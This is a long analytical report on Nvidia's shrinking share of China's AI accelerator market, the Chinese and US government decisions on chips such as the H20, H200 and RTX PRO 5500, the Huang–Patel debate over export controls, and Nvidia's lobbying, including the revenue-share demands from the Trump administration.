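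Figures for Nvidia's share of the data-centre chip market leave out much of the hardware it supplies to Chinese AI companies, because they exclude gaming and workstation cards even when the buyer installs them in a data centre. Chinese technology companies bought more than a million such cards in a single year to make up for a lack of computing power, according to a Financial Times story cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. Even if Nvidia filled every Chinese order for the RTX PRO 5500, its share of the data-centre chip market could still be close to zero.

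The measure also misses chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nvidia sells those to the owner of the foreign data centre, so they count as sales outside China. Official sales wouldn't include smuggled chips either, and several recent smuggling cases suggest that some buyers obtained Nvidia's restricted products that way.

### What IDC counted

The most detailed public figures come from IDC, a market research firm that counts shipments of AI accelerators and whose reports Reuters has seen. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* reported IDC's totals for 2025, and The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gave the numbers for individual Chinese companies. The fullest account of the first half of 2026 is *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* by 劉 (2026).

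The table combines the three. The 2026 numbers marked "about" for individual makers are calculated from their rounded shares, and the Chinese makers' 2025 shares are calculated from their shipments.

| Maker | Shipments, 2025 | Share | Shipments, January to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | about 140,000 | 7% |
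| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | Not reported | | about 60,000 | 3% |
| AMD (US) | 160,000 | 4% | Not reported | |
| All makers | about 4 million | | 2.008 million | |

Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators, 44% fewer than the roughly 1.2 million it shipped in the same months of 2025. IDC's growth rates imply a total market of about 1.9 million in that earlier period, which puts Nvidia's share at roughly 64%. Subtracting those numbers from the 2025 totals gives a share of about 47% for the second half of the year. If IDC counted the same products each time, Nvidia's share fell from 64% to 47% to 34% over three consecutive half-years.

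Nvidia still supplied almost two thirds of the market more than two years after the first US controls. The 2025 fall began around April, when Washington started requiring licences for the H20, and Beijing began discouraging purchases a few months later. The two governments acted so close together that the timing alone cannot show which did more damage.

Other suppliers more than replaced the missing Nvidia chips, at least in number. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer accelerators than a year earlier, while other suppliers together shipped about 640,000 more. Huawei accounted for less than half of that increase. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The gains went to a wider group of companies than Huang suggested when he said that the controls force American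 companies to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei.

Much of the growth was in chips other than GPUs, which companies usually design for a narrower range of AI calculations, such as inference. Shipments of these chips rose by almost 80% to 1.016 million and exceeded GPU shipments for the first time. GPU shipments fell by 26% to 991,000. Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon supplied 95% of the non-GPU chips, to government agencies, internet companies and telecoms operators.

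IDC expected GPU shipments in China to fall by only 9% over the whole of 2026. Because the first half was so weak, that forecast implies that shipments would be higher in the second half than a year earlier.

### Why other estimates are lower

An estimate by the brokerage Bernstein is closer to Huang's "effectively nothing". ABC News reported in June that Bernstein put Nvidia and Huawei at about 40% each of the Chinese market in 2025 and predicted that Nvidia would fall to about 8% in 2026 while Huawei rose to about 50%.

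These figures are hard to reconcile with IDC's. IDC expected total shipments to grow by 19% in 2026, to about 4.8 million. An 8% share of that would be about 380,000 chips, but Nvidia had already shipped 678,000 by the end of June. Even if it had shipped no more that year, it would have had 14% of IDC's expected total. The two firms may have measured different things, such as sales value and number of chips, or Bernstein's forecast may have been too low.

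凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) pointed out that IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they included the B200 and B300. US rules bar those two chips from China, and Beijing had discouraged purchases of the H20, so it is unclear what most of the 678,000 chips were. If IDC counted workstation cards that went into servers, Nvidia's share of true data-centre accelerators was well below 34%, and Huang's description would be less of an exaggeration.

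Nvidia used milder language with investors, describing its China business in May 2026 as "small but material", according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*.

A chip count is also a poor measure of computing power. IDC's total counts one Kunlunxin inference chip the same as one H200, so Chinese makers could supply most of the chips without supplying most of the computing power. They could also lead in inference and still be weak in training. Li (2026) drew that distinction in July in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. "Frontier training" means building the most advanced models.

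### How much can Chinese makers produce?

Huawei's accelerator shipments have grown quickly but not steadily. It shipped a little over 300,000 in the first half of 2025, about 500,000 in the second half and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. Half-yearly growth therefore slowed from around two thirds to less than a fifth. A limit on production would explain the slowdown, but so would the timing of a few large deliveries.

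Industry analysts told the Associated Press that Huawei's best commercial chips, the Ascend 950 series, were by some measures roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200. Huawei now has more trouble making enough chips than designing competitive ones.

Since 2020, US rules have prevented TSMC from making Huawei's advanced chips. Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and export controls keep SMIC from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns in one step. SMIC can print fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer of a chip several times. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors, which reduce the number of working chips from each silicon wafer.

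Memory is a second limit on Chinese production. Powerful accelerators need fast stacked memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. US rules have restricted its sale to China since December 2024, so a Chinese company that solves its manufacturing problems can still run short of finished accelerators. Huawei has announced its own stacked memory, but it has to make that in large quantities too.

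Huawei partly compensates for its weaker chips by linking thousands of them into large clusters. IDC also observed that competition was moving from the speed of each chip to how well many chips work together. But clusters need more chips, and factories are already short of capacity.

Chinese companies doubled their output of AI chips in 2026 but still could not satisfy the country's largest technology companies, Tom's Hardware reported, citing the Financial Times. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, had told the Associated Press in June that demand exceeded supply.

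These limits complicate Huang's account. US chip controls reduce the competition Huawei faces from Nvidia, but US controls on machinery and memory restrict how many chips Huawei can sell. If Washington lifted only the limits on Nvidia's chips, Huawei would face stronger competition while its supply problems remained.

### What Beijing blocked

The rival explanation for Nvidia's losses is that China itself shut the company out. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, Chinese officials discouraged or blocked at least four Nvidia products that US rules allowed, with or without a licence.

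Washington agreed in the summer of 2025 to license Nvidia's H20 data-centre accelerator again. China's cyberspace regulator then summoned Nvidia over alleged security weaknesses in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* reported that the pushback led Nvidia to leave China sales out of its third-quarter forecast.

In September 2025 the same regulator told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the RTX 6000D, a workstation card, and cancel their orders. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) attributed this to people familiar with the decision, which was not public. Several companies had already indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of the cards, so weak demand explains only part of the card's failure. Those planned purchases were still far smaller than the millions of RTX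 PRO 5500s that Chinese companies ordered a year later.

The Financial Times described a broader ban at the time, covering Nvidia's AI chips in general. Huang told reporters that he was "disappointed" and that China and the United States had "larger agendas to work out", an explanation that goes beyond US export controls.

In January 2026 Washington opened the way to export licences for the H200, a stronger chip. The Associated Press reported that Beijing had by then switched to encouraging domestic chips. President Trump said in May that China was blocking purchases even though the United States had approved the licences. Trump had a political interest in blaming Beijing, but his statement is notable because he heads the government whose export rules Nvidia was criticising.

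On 15 May 2026, while Huang was in Beijing with Trump's delegation, Chinese officials also ceased to issue import permits for a gaming card, the RTX 5090D V2. Nvidia had designed the card to meet US limits, and Chinese AI companies were using it in place of data-centre accelerators. The Next Web, which relayed the story from the Financial Times, said that China's customs administration had published no formal notice and that the reason was unknown.

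The industry ministry took a different position in September 2026. When it asked companies for their plans to buy the RTX PRO 5500, regulators signalled they intended to approve the purchases, according to The Information, cited in The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026).

The table sets the two governments' positions side by side.

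| Chip | Position of the US government | Position of the Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Licensed some sales from mid-2025 | Discouraged purchases |
| RTX 6000D | Required no licence | Told companies to cancel orders, September 2025 |
| H200 | Reviewed licences case by case from January 2026 | Blocked purchases, according to Trump |
| RTX 5090D V2 | Required no licence | Stopped import permits, May 2026 |
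| RTX PRO 5500 | Required no licence | Signalled approval, September 2026 |
| B300 | Barred sales | Never had to decide |

When reporters asked about the September news, Nvidia's spokesperson blamed both "outdated US export controls" and "China's own limits on US imports". The quotation confirms the Russian agency Sputnik's paraphrase, and Nvidia used the word "outdated" again in October. The spokesperson also complained that the US controls covered gaming products "released nearly a half a decade ago". This best fits the GeForce RTX 4090, which was four years old that autumn.

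### Which government's decision mattered more?

For chips that US rules allowed, Beijing's decisions mattered more than the US curbs. The RTX 6000D and the RTX PRO 5500 perform similarly, and Nvidia could sell both to China without a licence. Beijing stopped companies from buying the RTX 6000D, and the orders disappeared. A year later it signalled that it would approve the RTX PRO 5500, and within about three weeks Reuters reported orders for more than six million cards. Washington had not loosened its limits on either card in the meantime.

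The H200 case supports the same conclusion, since a looser US policy did not bring Nvidia the sales it hoped for. This case is less clear, because the licence conditions may have put some buyers off.

Neither comparison applies to the B300 and Nvidia's other leading chips. The United States has never allowed their sale to China, so nobody knows whether Beijing would let its companies buy them. Huang's estimate of the Chinese market depended on this. In August 2025 he told investors that the market could be worth $50 billion to Nvidia that year if it could offer competitive products.

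Nvidia could reply that US controls caused Beijing's hostility. Chinese officials told companies to stop buying the H20 and RTX 6000D on the grounds that chips from Huawei and Cambricon now matched them. Nvidia had weakened both chips to comply with US controls, which made them easier to match. If Nvidia had been able to sell its best chips, Chinese officials would have found it much harder to tell companies to do without them.

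This is a good argument, but it cannot account for the whole loss. ABC News noted that Chinese companies have rushed to develop their own chips since the United States began to cut off Huawei in 2019, but the Chinese government had made domestic chips a goal several years earlier. Nvidia would probably have lost some of its 95% share even under looser rules. Beijing also blocked the H200, which Nvidia had not weakened.

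### What the order for weaker cards shows

The order suggests that Chinese chipmakers can't meet demand. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would have little reason to order millions of workstation cards if they could get enough of Huawei's best chips, which are much faster. Alibaba's order is especially strong evidence of a shortage because the company owns T-Head, China's second-largest maker of AI accelerators by IDC's count.

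The orders are for six million cards, one and a half times the number of AI accelerators that IDC counted in China in 2025, though each card is weaker than a typical data-centre accelerator.

Besides a shortage of Chinese chips, software may explain some of the orders. Developers have written much of the world's AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving it to a Huawei chip takes time and can introduce errors, so some companies may prefer a slower Nvidia card to a faster Chinese chip. Beijing's change of policy suggests that the shortage was the larger problem, because a government that wants companies to use domestic chips has little reason to make an exception for convenience. Trade diplomacy may also have contributed, since The News International reported in the same week that the United States and China had agreed on $30 billion in tariff cuts.

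Either reason supports Nvidia's claim that it would sell more in China if it could, but weakens its claim that Chinese rivals have replaced it. If Huawei had taken over the market, looser rules would bring Nvidia few new sales. Both claims can be true only if the replacement is still under way, so that Nvidia could win back customers now but not in a few years. IDC's figures are consistent with that, although one round of orders can't show how much time Nvidia has.

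Beijing's approval may last only as long as the shortage of domestic chips. If the government treats Nvidia's cards as a stopgap, it can withdraw permission again, as it did with the RTX 5090D V2. Nvidia's sales would then depend on how fast Huawei and its suppliers expand, even if Washington removed its own limits.

The loss of market share has also cost Nvidia less money than Huang's figures suggest. Its data-centre revenue more than doubled to $89 billion in the quarter it reported in August 2026, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026). At that rate, $50 billion is less than two months of sales. Nvidia also warned of memory component shortages, so it could not simply have made extra chips for China. Some of the chips it might have sold there went to customers elsewhere. The clearest direct loss was the $5.5 billion charge over the H20.

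## Would looser rules help or harm US security?

The evidence suggests that looser rules would do US security more harm than good over the next few years, because Chinese AI developers are short of computing power and faster American chips would give them more of it. Nvidia argues that the United States loses more by keeping the company out of China than it would by letting it sell there. Nvidia expects that sales would keep China building on American technology, but that is a longer-term forecast.

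### Nvidia's argument

Huang defended chip sales at length in April 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said he was undecided and would argue the other side. Huang's argument has four steps:

1. About half of the world's AI developers are in China, and they will build AI on whatever chips they can get.
2. If they use Nvidia's chips, they write their software for CUDA, and the models they publish run best on American hardware.
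3. If they can't buy Nvidia's chips, they write for Huawei's instead, and their purchases help Huawei grow.
4. As Chinese models spread to other countries, customers there have a reason to buy the Chinese chips on which those models run best.

Huang was especially worried about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to use. He told Patel it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. He described the AI industry as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom and applications at the top, and wanted the United States to win every layer, including chips.

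He said American customers should have the best chips first and in the largest numbers, but that Nvidia should also be free to compete in China. He had made a similar case in October 2025, when Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying it was "a mistake" for China's researchers not to build AI on American technology.

Huang also argued that the controls cannot work because China already has enough computing power, and plenty of energy, so its companies can make up for weaker chips by running more of them. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped in its record year, Huang answered "millions". IDC counted 812,000 Huawei accelerators in China in 2025, so Huang was either including other kinds of chip or exaggerating. He also said the United States had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else. If that is even roughly right, China is still very far behind.

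The blogger thezvi warned in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang was "talking his agenda and book", meaning he was arguing for his company's interests. That is a reason to check Huang's figures, but it doesn't make his argument wrong.

Chinese sales would also bring in money for research, which could help Nvidia stay ahead of Huawei, though Nvidia does not seem short of money. Asked why the company didn't develop several kinds of chip at once, Huang said it could, but had no better idea than its current design. He added that he would put any extra money into that design, so Chinese revenue might still help a little.

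### Does selling chips keep China dependent on CUDA?

An AI model runs as many small programs, called kernels, which engineers tune to a particular chip's memory, number formats and links. CUDA gives developers ready-made kernels and tools for finding errors, but only for Nvidia's chips. A developer who moves to another chip has to replace the kernels and retest the model, and often gets slower results at first. CUDA becomes more useful as more people use it, because they share code and solve each other's problems. Huang compared it with x86 and ARM, the designs behind most computer and phone processors, because those designs are also hard to replace.

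Patel objected that large AI companies already use several kinds of chip. The American company Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Huang replied that switching takes a lot of work. Both can be right, because a large company can pay engineers to do that work and a small one often can't. CUDA therefore probably does least to keep companies as large as ByteDance and Alibaba on Nvidia's chips, and they are also the biggest buyers.

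Patel also noted that strong Chinese competitors emerged even though Tesla cars and iPhones sold well in China. Huang said the comparison failed because software developers can't change brands as easily as drivers can.

So far the dependence has continued despite the controls. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, observed that Chinese developers still trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips more than three years after the controls began. Huang said in April 2026 that China's open models were built on Nvidia's technology. But he also said that the controls had forced Chinese developers to turn to their own chip designs, and the rapid growth in shipments of Huawei's and other Chinese chips in 2026 supports that claim.

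The RTX PRO 5500 weakens the case for letting China buy more powerful chips. It runs CUDA, so every card delivered to China helps keep developers there on American software. If the goal is to keep China dependent on CUDA, the United States can pursue it by allowing sales of moderately powerful chips, without also allowing the B300.

Nvidia could reply that developers will tune their most important models to the chips they use for training, and that a desktop card is a poor substitute for an accelerator. Nvidia will also deliver too few of the cards to keep many developers on CUDA.

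### Does a lack of computing power hold China back?

Supporters of the controls argue that chips limit Chinese AI more than talent or energy does. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, wrote that Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage the critical bottleneck (CNAS, 2026). Patel told Huang that DeepSeek's founder and the leaders of Alibaba's Qwen team had made similar statements. Executives who want looser rules have a reason to talk about shortages, so the orders for millions of RTX PRO 5500s are better evidence.

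Huang argued that clever algorithms can make up for weaker hardware, and gave DeepSeek's work as an example. Better algorithms reduce the computing power a model needs, but American developers can use published methods too, and they have more chips to run them on.

Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, explained that the number of chips matters because training the largest models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, and companies need more to serve customers and test new ideas. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, rather than training or running its public models. An advantage can also grow, since more chips lead to better products, which bring in more revenue for further research.

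Patel's main example was hacking. Shortly before the interview, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious weaknesses in widely used software. Anthropic withheld it from the public so that companies could fix the weaknesses first. Patel argued that if a Chinese developer had reached that level earlier, American companies would not have had that time to prepare. He added that a government that can run a million copies of a hacking model is more dangerous than one that can run a thousand. Computing power therefore matters for security when it is used to run models as well as to train them.

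Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, which was abundant in China. Even if he was right about training, that does not address the point about running many copies. He wanted American and Chinese researchers to agree on what not to use AI for, and accepted there was "no guarantee either way" that selling chips would prevent attacks.

### How large is the gap?

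The Institute for Progress estimated how much new AI computing power each country would gain from chips made in 2026. It converted different chips into equivalent numbers of Nvidia B300s, based on their speed with 8-bit numbers. It then repeated the calculation assuming developers would make full use of 4-bit numbers, which newer chips can process faster. For H200 exports, it modelled nine scenarios that varied Chinese demand, Chinese subsidies and how much Nvidia could expand production.

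| Scenario for chips made in 2026 | US advantage with 8-bit numbers | US advantage with 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No exports to China and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 exports | 1.3 to 4.0 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

In an earlier report on exports of Blackwell chips, the Institute for Progress estimated the advantage at 31 times without exports or smuggling. These figures cover one year's new chips, not all the chips each country owns. Patel cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. All the estimates show a large gap, but they differ too much to support a precise figure.

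Older chips can close much of the gap if a buyer gets enough of them. The Institute for Progress calculated that Chinese developers could use H200s to match an American training system for about 50% more. For inference, the cost ranged from almost the same to five times as much, depending on the work. Nvidia's advertised thirtyfold inference advantage for Blackwell over the H200 was based on conditions that favoured Blackwell and did not account for the chips' prices.

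### Would Nvidia's chips replace Huawei's or add to them?

If every Nvidia chip sold in China replaced a Huawei chip of equal power, Huawei would lose revenue and China would gain no computing power. China would gain computing power if its companies bought Nvidia chips in addition to Huawei's.

Patel pressed Huang on how Nvidia could beat Huawei because its chips were much better, and yet make no difference to what China could do. Huang replied that buyers settle for the only choice they have when a better one isn't available. That explains why they would return to Nvidia, but not why better chips would leave China's computing power unchanged. Huang later conceded that "of course we're going to send them compute", but argued that the benefits to American technology were worth it.

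For now, Nvidia's chips would mostly add to China's total supply. The Institute for Progress expected even Huawei's highest output to fall well short of Chinese demand, so Huawei could sell everything it made whether or not Nvidia returned. It also expected Beijing to protect domestic chipmakers by telling companies to buy Chinese chips, whatever Washington did. Chinese chipmakers were already expanding, and the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many processor dies for Huawei at the end of 2026 as at the beginning.

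Beijing's later decisions are consistent with that. It blocked the H200 but signalled that it would allow the RTX PRO 5500 when companies were short of chips. If the government continues to import only what Chinese makers can't supply, Nvidia's sales will raise China's computing power without taking many customers from Huawei. The United States would suffer the harm Patel described and get little of the benefit Huang promised.

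But the forecasts of Chinese production may have been too low. CNAS calculated that the January 2026 licensing rule could allow exports equivalent to almost 900,000 H200s, more than twice China's expected output for the year, which implies an expected output of less than 450,000 H200 equivalents. IDC counted 572,000 accelerators shipped by Huawei alone in the first half of 2026. According to the Institute for Progress, the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so those shipments would equal about 430,000 H200s if every chip matched the 910C. Many were probably weaker, and some may have come from stock, but the comparison suggests that China had more chips of its own than the controls' supporters expected.

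Selling to China may also leave fewer chips for American buyers. H200s and Blackwell accelerators need much of the same stacked memory and manufacturing capacity. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put potential Chinese demand at $40 billion to $50 billion and predicted that Chinese buyers would compete directly with Nvidia's existing customers. The RTX PRO 5500 uses a cheaper kind of memory, so it competes less with those accelerators for supply. TechRadar found signs that Nvidia was moving GB202 chips from its RTX 5090 gaming card to professional cards, which would hurt gamers first.

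### Can the US keep the chips from the Chinese military?

BIS has justified the controls mainly by the risk that China will use advanced chips for weapons, military planning and intelligence. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that the United States cannot feasibly control who gets access to exported H200s or what they use them for. It argued that sales to commercial buyers would therefore also help prohibited military users.

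The same concern applies to the RTX PRO 5500, which is not covered by the January rule's requirements to screen remote users. But a military project that needs a few thousand chips could probably get them from Huawei, so no limit on Nvidia's sales would keep AI out of the Chinese armed forces. The controls are more likely to hinder work that needs a very large number of chips, such as training a leading model or running hacking software on a huge scale. The military argument for controls is therefore stronger for limiting China's total computing power than for blocking a particular shipment.

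### How many H200s is the order worth?

The order can also be expressed in H200s, which makes it easier to compare with these estimates. Dividing the RTX PRO 5500's estimated total processing performance (TPP) by the H200's gives the comparison by computing power:

4,750 ÷ 15,832 = 0.30

Doing the same with memory bandwidth, in GB per second, gives almost the same result:

1,398 ÷ 4,800 = 0.29

A buyer therefore needs between three and four cards to match one H200 on either measure.

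| RTX PRO 5500 cards | H200 equivalents by computing power | H200 equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million (the three companies' order) | 900,000 | 874,000 |
| 600,000 (10% of all Chinese orders) | 180,000 | 175,000 |
| 300,000 (5% of all Chinese orders, or 10% of the three companies' order) | 90,000 | 87,000 |
| 150,000 (5% of the three companies' order) | 45,000 | 44,000 |

The bandwidth figures come from published specifications, but the computing figures depend on the assumption that Nvidia slowed the card to stay below the US limit. If the card ran at the RTX 5090's full speed, which would put it over the limit, three million cards would have the computing power of about 1.27 million H200s.

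Sparsity can distort these comparisons. TechInsights put the H200's computing power at 13 times the H20's, but it included the gain from sparsity only for the H200. Without that gain, the H200 is about 6.7 times as powerful.

Number format matters too. The H200 can't calculate with 4-bit numbers, while Blackwell cards run about twice as fast with them as with 8-bit ones. Wccftech's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell Server Edition Packs Over 10K Cores* shows this for a related card. For 4-bit work, the RTX PRO 5500 therefore has about 60% of an H200's computing power, and three million cards would equal 1.8 million H200s. The Institute for Progress had assumed that China would get this ability only from smuggled Blackwell chips. It also noted in late 2025 that leading developers were beginning to use 4-bit numbers but still used 8-bit ones more often.

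### Why the comparison suits inference better than training

The figures in H200 equivalents don't account for the links between chips. The RTX PRO 5500 connects to the rest of the computer through PCIe 5.0, as ServerNews reported, at roughly 64 GB per second in each direction. The H200 has direct links to other chips in the same server that carry about 450 GB per second each way.

Suppose each chip in a training system calculates for 0.1 seconds and then has to send 10 GB of results to the others before it can continue. The RTX PRO 5500 takes about 0.16 seconds to send them, so it calculates only 39% of the time. The H200 takes about 0.02 seconds, so it calculates 82% of the time. In this example, three million cards would do the training work of about 430,000 H200s, not 900,000. The numbers are only illustrative. Engineers can avoid some of the delay by having chips calculate and send at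 the same time, and in a system with thousands of chips, the network between servers also slows the H200.

Slow links between cards matter little for inference with models that fit on one card, so the 900,000 figure is much closer to what the cards can do.

Matching the computing power of one H200 with these cards also takes far more electricity, about 2,000 watts compared with up to 700 for the H200 itself. Huang is right that a country with enough electricity can make up for weaker chips, but it still has to get enough of those chips.

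### Are the rules too loose?

Supporters of the controls can also call them outdated, but for being too loose. The Institute for Progress argued that the United States has to limit how many chips it sells China as well as withhold its best ones. The Carnegie Endowment made the same point about the H200, writing that the important question was whether the United States sold China a few hundred thousand of those chips or several million.

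The three companies' order shows how large the gap in the rules is. IAPS estimated that licensed H200 exports could reach at most 890,000 chips, which would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level. Three million RTX PRO 5500s would provide about as much computing power, without a licence or a cap.

Nvidia expected to deliver far fewer. If it filled 5% to 10% of all Chinese orders, China would receive the equivalent of 90,000 to 180,000 H200s, about a tenth to a fifth of the cap. That would still be a useful addition to China's computing power, and only Nvidia's production plans limit it to that amount.

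Renting chips abroad exposed a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described growing interest in Congress in restricting remote access to advanced chips, just as the government was reopening H200 sales. It said the two developments together sent "mixed signals" about US goals.

Nvidia itself began restricting such rentals in November, a week before BIS extended its licence requirement to many foreign data centres. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on partners, and that the black market price of a B300 rack had risen to $2.8 million. The black market shows that some restricted chips get through, but the high price suggests that the controls make them scarce.

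Closing the gap for desktop cards would require BIS to monitor products that designers, engineers and gamers also use, and fewer sales would give Chinese developers more reason to leave CUDA. Limiting the number of cards per customer would be less disruptive than a ban, though buyers could try to evade the limit by ordering through several companies.

### Which forecasts have held up?

Both sides rely on forecasts, some of which can already be checked. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of H200s if Washington allowed it, because Beijing had not restricted that chip. According to President Trump, Beijing then blocked the purchases, so H200 sales did not cause the steep fall in the American advantage that the institute had modelled for unlimited sales.

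They also expected Huawei to have no chip that matched the H200 before the end of 2027. By June 2026, analysts were telling the Associated Press that Huawei's Ascend 950 series was comparable by some measures. This supports Huang's view that Huawei is catching up quickly, although it doesn't show that US controls are the reason.

Huang's prediction that Chinese chips will spread around the world remains untested. Huawei would first need to make enough chips to meet demand at home and still export many. Patel doubted that Huawei's chips would be competitive, because the controls on chipmaking machines could keep the company on older manufacturing methods while Nvidia moved to newer ones. Huang replied that better chip design and software mattered more than manufacturing, and that Huawei would not stay on its current methods. If he is right about Huawei's progress, the controls will give the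 United States less time than their supporters hope.

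## How does the comment fit Nvidia's lobbying on sales to China?

By the time of its October comment, Nvidia had been pressing the US government for looser rules for almost two years. In that time it won permission to sell China the H20 and H200, but not its best chips. The limits on computing power and memory bandwidth that shaped the RTX PRO 5500 stayed in place. Nvidia repeated a public complaint when it called the rules "outdated", and asked for nothing specific. It seems to have made its detailed requests in private, often in Huang's meetings with President Trump.

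### The attack on the AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the "AI Diffusion" rule, which set quotas on AI chip sales to most countries. Nvidia attacked the rule the same day in a blog post by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions* quoted him calling the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" that would "weaken America's global competitiveness".

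Finkle also claimed that the rule would restrict "mainstream computing applications", which is hard to accept given the administration's exemptions. They left 18 allies without any limits and let buyers elsewhere order the equivalent of about 1,700 advanced GPUs without a licence, more than most mainstream users need.

The post credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation for American success in AI. PC Gamer read this as an attempt to win over the incoming president. Four months later, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The decision gave Nvidia easier access to many other countries but not to China, where the older controls still applied.

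### The H20 and the 15% that Nvidia never paid

Nvidia had less success at first with the H20, an accelerator whose performance it had reduced for China. In April 2025 Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The White House then paused its planned H20 restrictions, according to two unnamed sources in WBHM's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, but the government imposed its licence requirement later that month.

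The administration changed course again in July, days after Huang met Trump at the White House. Two Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Raja Krishnamoorthi, objected in a letter published by Meeks's office. They cited a New York Times report that Trump had made the decision during that meeting. They also said officials' description of the H20 restrictions as a "negotiating chip" contradicted sworn testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS.

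In August, news organisations reported that Nvidia and its rival AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. But Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% and had not published a regulation requiring it, according to *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025). Nvidia also warned in a stock exchange filing that such a request could expose it to lawsuits. Kress thought H20 sales could reach $5 billion in a quarter, and 15% of that would be $750 million.

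The "15% deal" was a government demand for a share of Nvidia's H20 revenue, which Nvidia never paid, although many reports still describe it as an agreement. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators under oath in December 2026 that he had refused because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reported that Nvidia had shipped few H20s under the licences and had paid no share of the revenue.

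### The H200 and the 25% charge

Nvidia wanted to sell China more than the H20. In August 2025 Huang called sales of Blackwell chips to China "a real possibility", and at the end of October he told reporters that the decision was up to Trump. Trump instead allowed the older H200, announcing on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue.

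Huang later told two House committees that he and Trump settled on 25% after Trump first asked for 50% and Huang offered 15%, according to the interview transcript cited in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). On $10 billion of sales, the difference between 50% and 25% would be $2.5 billion.

Teter gave a slightly different account, in which Huang was closer to an adviser than a negotiator. He recalled Trump asking what would happen if he added a fee of 5%, 10%, 15% or 25%, and said Huang's role was to explain the commercial effects. In both accounts, Trump set the fee in conversation with the company that would pay it.

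When BIS published the licensing rule in January 2026, Nvidia applauded Trump for letting American chipmakers compete "to support high paying jobs and manufacturing in America", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Opposition to the policy was not limited to Democrats. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first administration, told a House committee that it was a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

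After Teter's interview, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees wrote that Nvidia had helped Chinese companies, including Alibaba, negotiate the security conditions of licences for H200 chips. Nvidia announced in February that the US government had approved a first licence, but according to Trump, Beijing then blocked purchases.

### How much did Huang's meetings matter?

The table lists Huang's reported meetings with Trump and what followed each of them.

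| Date | Meeting | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Dinner at Mar-a-Lago | The White House paused the H20 restrictions, then imposed them the same month |
| July 2025 | White House | The administration allowed H20 sales again within days |
| 3 December 2025 | Meeting on export controls | Trump approved H200 sales five days later |
| May 2026 | Trump's delegation to Beijing | China stopped import permits for the RTX 5090D V2 |
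| 29 September 2026 | White House meeting of AI executives | No change to the chip limits before the October comment |

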